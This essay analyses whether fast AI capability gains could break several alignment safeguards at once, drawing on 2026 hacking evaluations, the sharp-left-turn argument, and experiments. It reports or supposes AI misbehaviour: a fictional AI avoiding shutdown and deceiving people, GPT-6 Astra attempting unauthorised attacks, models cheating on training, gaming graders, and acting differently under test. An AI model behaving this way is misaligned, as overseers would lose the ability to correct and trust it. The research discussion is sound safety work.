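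Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This makes Pope's first route more plausible, because AI researchers could supply better methods. It also makes fast gains harder for outsiders to anticipate, since they can count data centres but not unpublished ideas. However, Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits Tadepalli's argument that computing power limits the pace. This evidence doesn't show whether the new methods make AIs easier or harder to align.

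### Capability tests in 2026

There is good evidence that progress has accelerated. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It estimates that its combined index of benchmark scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, without a sudden jump.

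Hacking is a better candidate for a jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether an AI can exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

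Anyone who had planned their defences around the earlier trend therefore had about seven months less than they expected. Seven months is a long time for a security team, but the break is much smaller than the one Yudkowsky saw between chimpanzees and humans. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz sees no break in the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and for Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. But he considers that ability a trend break in itself, and thinks hacking skills had crossed a frightening threshold. His reading fits both sides of the 2021 debate fairly well.

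Epoch AI is less sure about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might also have found many of these flaws if anyone had paid for the search. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software.

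The rush to repair software resembles the example of the twelve problems, since in both, many problems arrive together and many teams work on them in parallel. It also shows that developers who notice a fast gain can sometimes hold a model back while others prepare. But a software flaw is usually easier to define and test for than a flaw in an AI's goals, so the precedent may not apply to alignment.

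The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the most dramatic result. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up when performance was already rising rapidly. AISI then built harder networks. In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the hardest of them, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every completed run.

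When a model goes from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding, the underlying skills may have improved much less sharply. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on individual hacking tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and only from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

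Such gains can add up. If an attack had twenty independent steps and allowed no retries, an AI that succeeded at each step 85% of the time would complete the attack about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the attack about 82% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attacks allow retries and Irregular's tasks were not the steps of AISI's test. But it shows how an AI's skills could improve gradually, as Christiano expects, while what it can do with them jumps suddenly, as Yudkowsky expects.

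The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team watching it, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of fast progress in one field, but it is not evidence of misalignment, because the model was doing what the testers had asked. The result matters for P2 because an AI that can break into networks may also be better able to escape, and some good behaviour may depend on the AI having no chance to escape.

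### Warnings and waiting periods

OpenAI had some warning of what GPT-6 Astra would be able to do. In August 2026, it announced that the model's preliminary test results were so strong that it could not rule out "Critical", its top level of cyber risk. By the time it released the model about a month later, OpenAI was monitoring all of the model's work, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

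This counts somewhat against P4, though the warning was about what the model could do, not what it would choose to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Developers can apparently foresee that a model will get better at hacking without being able to foresee or prevent every change in how it uses that skill.

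In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests gaining time by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In the example, one team could repair two or three of the twelve problems in that time, and four teams could repair them all in about 90 days. The wait would help little with problems that nobody noticed before it ended.

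Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that depend on progress instead of dates. Companies would agree not to pass a given level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. One possible measure of capability is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore keep to a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

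Other companies would also need a way to check that a slowdown was real. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log how it uses its chips and publish the share that goes to capabilities research. They think companies could too easily cheat on basic disclosures, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight figures are the most relevant to item 15, since they concern people's ability to respond as well as the speed of progress.

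Slowing down can also make later gains more sudden. In 2021 Christiano said that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. By then the AIs could be far better than human researchers, and the acceleration would come all at once. This effect would probably be small after a three-month wait, but it could be large if a ban lasted for years and then collapsed.

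## Whether alignment properties would fail together

A fast capability gain would cause the kind of harm item 15 describes only if it broke alignment properties. P2 and P3 therefore require a reason why an AI's good behaviour would not improve along with its other abilities.

### Why goals might not keep up with skills

Yudkowsky gives his reason in items 21 and 22. An AI with a false belief will make wrong predictions, which training will correct. There is roughly one right answer about what the world is like, so many kinds of training push an AI towards it. But if an AI's goal matches what its developers want only in the cases they test, the AI will score perfectly and training won't change the goal. He adds in item 22 that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find, and that alignment has no such core. He concludes, in MIRI's edition, that "capabilities generalize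 further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far".

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares develops this claim into the idea of a "sharp left turn". He argues that an AI learns the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well from very different tasks, but that those lessons are useful for almost any goal, and nothing comparable moves the AI's goal towards ours.

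*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, gives a more concrete version. Suppose flawed training data teaches an AI that answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2. When the AI later models a suspension bridge, this mistake will keep the model from working, and the AI will probably track it down because it wants the model to work. Suppose instead that flawed ratings teach an AI to seem nice and also to make people dependent on it. The AI may notice that it makes people dependent, but it will judge this behavior by the goals it already has, so it may well continue.

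This explains why a flawed goal would persist, but not why it would do more damage as the AI becomes more capable, which P2 requires. The damage could grow because the AI gains new options, as in Arbital's example of the AI that produces smiles. It could also grow because the AI's restraints start to get in its way, as Soares illustrates with a fictional company called OpenMind.

OpenMind trains its AIs in video games and simulations. They learn to pursue objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one AI becomes far more capable. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works, because it makes the AI's beliefs more accurate. But the training to accept removal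 fails, because an AI that has been switched off can't pursue its objective. The AI starts avoiding shutdown, and deceives people when that helps.

In item 24, Yudkowsky compares such restraints to training a system on arithmetic until it understands addition and then asking it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer on familiar problems, but the answer conflicts with everything else it has learned about addition.

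Soares thus predicts that training will last if it also makes the AI more effective and fail if it hinders the AI. This supports P3 better than the argument that many problems would arise in a short time. If an AI becomes able to work out how its restraints hinder it, all the restraints that do so are at risk at once, even if progress up to that point was slow.

The argument assumes that the AI's goal is already wrong when its abilities start growing quickly. An AI that wanted people to be able to correct it would have no reason to get around the shutdown training. Yudkowsky replies in item 23 that MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent formula describing an AI that accepts being shut down without also seeking it, and did not find one. That is some evidence that the problem is hard, though a trained network may accept correction without following such a formula.

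The argument is also hard to test. Soares doesn't count an AI's correct answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, since an AI can know what people value without caring about it. He admits that most of the advance evidence he expects has already arrived, which he calls inconvenient. He could change his mind if AIs passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't say which ones.

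### Item 15 and the sharp left turn

Item 15 is about speed and timing, whereas the sharp left turn is about capabilities working in more new situations than alignment does. In 2022 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, and her colleagues split the sharp left turn into three main claims and two optional ones. The table matches all five claims with the premises of item 15.

| Claim in the sharp left turn | Closest premise of item 15 |
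|---|---|
| An AI's capabilities extend to many fields it did not train for | None, though P1 may result from it |
| Optional: they do so in all fields at the same time | None, though it could help to explain P3 |
| Optional: they do so in a sudden transition | P1, although a fast gain need not be sudden |
| Alignment techniques that used to work stop working | P2 |
| People don't notice in time, or notice but can't fix the problem in time | P1 and P4 |

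P3 has no exact counterpart, because an AI can gain several abilities at once without several safeguards failing. If an AI became good at chemistry, law and hacking in the same month, its developers might lose only one safeguard, such as their ability to check its chemistry work.

Either claim could be true without the other. If capabilities outpaced alignment over twenty years, Soares's problem would remain, but the failures would not happen all at once. A fast gain could also leave an AI's goals unchanged and still break several conditions developers relied on. For example, reviewers might no longer understand its code, and it might start to recognise when it was being tested.

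Krakovna and her colleagues also suggest how a sudden transition could happen. An AI may improve steadily at many skills while lacking one that limits how well it can use the rest. Their example is an AI that learns that it is an AI and how its developers train and use it, which could let it make much better use of abilities it already had. The same change could undermine several safeguards, since an AI that understands its situation can behave differently in tests than in real use.

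### What a common cause changes

Suppose ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one safeguard fails and a one in ten billion chance that all ten do. If a single cause determines whether they fail, there is a 10% chance that all ten fail, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is one in both cases.

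Whether the common cause is bad news depends on how the safeguards work together:

- **Backups.** If any one safeguard is enough to prevent disaster, a common cause raises the chance of disaster from one in ten billion to one in ten.
- **Joint requirements.** If every safeguard has to hold, a common cause lowers the chance of disaster from 65% to 10%.

Yudkowsky writes of "alignment-required" invariants, which suggests that every condition has to hold. If so, simultaneous failure isn't an extra danger in itself, and someone who thought the conditions were independent should be more worried than someone who accepted P3. Simultaneous failure would still make repairs harder, as in the example of the twelve problems.

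AI companies mostly rely on combining several safety techniques, so that if one fails, others may still work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this defence in depth and compares seven alignment techniques on seven ways they can fail. Adding a technique helps only to the extent that it fails in different circumstances from the others.

Real safeguards are probably somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event that breaks all ten, and that each also has its own weaknesses, which bring its total chance of failure to 10%. The chance that all ten fail is then about 5%. An eleventh safeguard with the same vulnerability would barely change that figure, so developers would reduce the risk much more by working on the shared vulnerability.

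Several alignment properties could plausibly fail together if an AI behaves according to what it thinks its graders want. OpenAI reports that several leading models, partway through training, have reasoned explicitly about what the grader wants without special prompting. If such a model does well on tests of honesty, obedience and harmlessness, the three results might only show that it is good at guessing what graders like. Reading the model's written reasoning would not be a fully independent check, since a model can act on its beliefs about graders without writing them down.

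### The case that alignment will keep up

Pope thinks alignment techniques will mostly survive gains in capability. To support this, he lists eight techniques and eleven advances from recent AI research, and he expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance. One pairing combines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, with a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. Pope expects that developers who had worked out the feedback technique under the old rule could use it under the new one.

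He does expect some interference. If a new design lets a model look things up in a database, for example, developers may have to adjust their settings and monitor an extra component. He thinks ordinary engineering can handle this, especially since the researchers behind the advances weren't even trying to keep them compatible with alignment techniques. His main exception is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because a different design may need different tools.

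This exception matters because looking inside a model is one of the few ways to catch an AI that behaves well only because it expects a test. A new design could make the tools for doing this stop working just as the AI became more capable.

Pope also proposes picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. This would test P2 well for ordinary advances but P3 only weakly, because it tries one pair at a time. Unless researchers compared results across pairs, they would miss an advance that weakened several techniques together.

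Most of the eleven advances also make training cheaper or more stable rather than giving an AI a new kind of ability. One commenter agreed that these advances wouldn't break alignment but thought larger ones were the real concern. Another asked whether training that keeps a chatbot from offending people would keep an AI biologist from killing patients. Pope answered that developers could give the biologist feedback on its biology too. With feedback only on its language, the restraint could still carry over if the AI connected its words to its biological designs. If it didn't, the AI couldn't use its skill at planning in words to do better biology, so it would be less capable as well.

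Pope is more worried about AIs that choose their own training data, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its design. He still considers this manageable, but thinks the long-term effects of training models on the output of earlier models are harder to predict.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, goes further in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and people can recognise a good outcome long before they can bring it about. Young children, for example, know what they want well before they know how to get it. AI training seems to fit this pattern, since the reward model that scores a model's answers often works well even though it is just a small addition to a much larger network. A cautious judge can also treat anything uncertain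 as bad, whereas an AI acting in the world has to handle uncertainty much more precisely.

This is a good reason to expect capable AIs to understand human values. Soares would agree that they will, but he worries about what they will want. Millidge says it is not yet clear exactly how to instil values in some kinds of AI. Millidge also accepts that an AI which directly optimizes against a reward model may find the reward model's mistakes, particularly if the AI is much more powerful.

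That concession matters a great deal for P2. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one plan in a thousand, and the AI prefers those plans when it finds them. An AI that considers ten plans will find such a plan about 1% of the time, while one that considers 10,000 will almost always find one, even though the judge is no less accurate. Treating plans as bad when the judge is uncertain about them would help only if the judge could detect its uncertainty about the plans it wrongly approves.

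Byrnes accepts part of Millidge's case. He agrees that people can teach an AI preferences about things nobody can do yet, since he is certainly against making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. But he replies that the AI also needs a motive to follow those preferences, and that the motive has to survive as the AI keeps discovering new ideas and options. He doubts that people will supervise AIs closely enough to keep clarifying what they want, and he sees the same problem with Ev's humans. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much independence people will give AIs.

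### Experiments on many behaviours at once

A small change in training can alter many behaviours. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated areas. Anthropic found something similar in November 2025 in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes this research as showing that narrow misbehaviour can lead to harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research. The suggested explanation is that training selects a harmful persona, or character, which then shapes the model's behaviour everywhere.

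These results support the idea of a common cause, but they don't show that a capability gain would be such a cause. The models started to misbehave because of what they learned, without any jump in ability.

A common cause may also be easier to monitor than ten separate ones. The AI researcher Owain Evans has worked on persona vectors, patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. According to Qureshi, researchers can use them to turn a trait up or down.

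Good behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models with the same amount of computing power. They trained one with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For the other, they replaced 5% of the data with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

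The same researchers compared alignment scores across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that the tests ranked the models identically. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% by chance. Alignment properties in these models therefore seem partly related but not governed by one cause, which is closest to the mixed case in the example of the ten safeguards. A sudden capability gain could still make properties that vary separately today change together.

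### Experiments on whether alignment lasts

If the failed-fixes reading of item 15 is right, training that makes a model more capable should weaken the effects of earlier alignment training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

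On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy that had read about good AIs did best and the copy that had read about bad AIs did worst. Those two copies scored about the same on most tests of realistic chat. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. The documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less, and further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did.

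This result is a reason to test alignment techniques also on situations unlike those in training. But it isn't clear evidence that capability training damages alignment, because the effect of the bad documents also faded, and alignment improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except one about blackmail. The experiment used only one kind of document, and OpenAI suggests that other kinds, or an earlier start, might have more lasting effects.

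The evidence on whether techniques work on larger models is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents worked on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training time for each attempt. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size (4.5 times for deception).

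The researchers applied each method afresh to the larger model, rather than making an aligned model more capable and checking whether it stayed aligned. The result is therefore good evidence for Pope's view that developers can reuse their techniques, but little evidence about whether a repair would survive a later capability gain. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That test would have been much closer to what item 15 describes.

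They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This somewhat supports Christiano's hope that AI will speed up the repairs. But the two models were close in ability, and a fast capability gain might leave a much larger gap.

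Fixing one problem sometimes makes another worse, so in this experiment the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten problems. Developers can only do this for problems they know how to measure. The researchers warn that some failures have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models. This warning is close to Yudkowsky's concern about foresight. They also expect that harder failures may appear only over days of work, so alignment research could progress more slowly than capabilities research.

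The safeguards in the main experiment could also have failed together. Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and checked them for cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audits, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected all of these steps. The checks caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and none of those methods was reported as best.

### Safety that depends on limited ability

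Some conditions that keep AI safe have clearly held so far. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* judged that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing their work directly, though some records were long enough for AI help to be useful. A large enough gain in capability would make the work too hard for people to understand, whatever happened to the models' goals.
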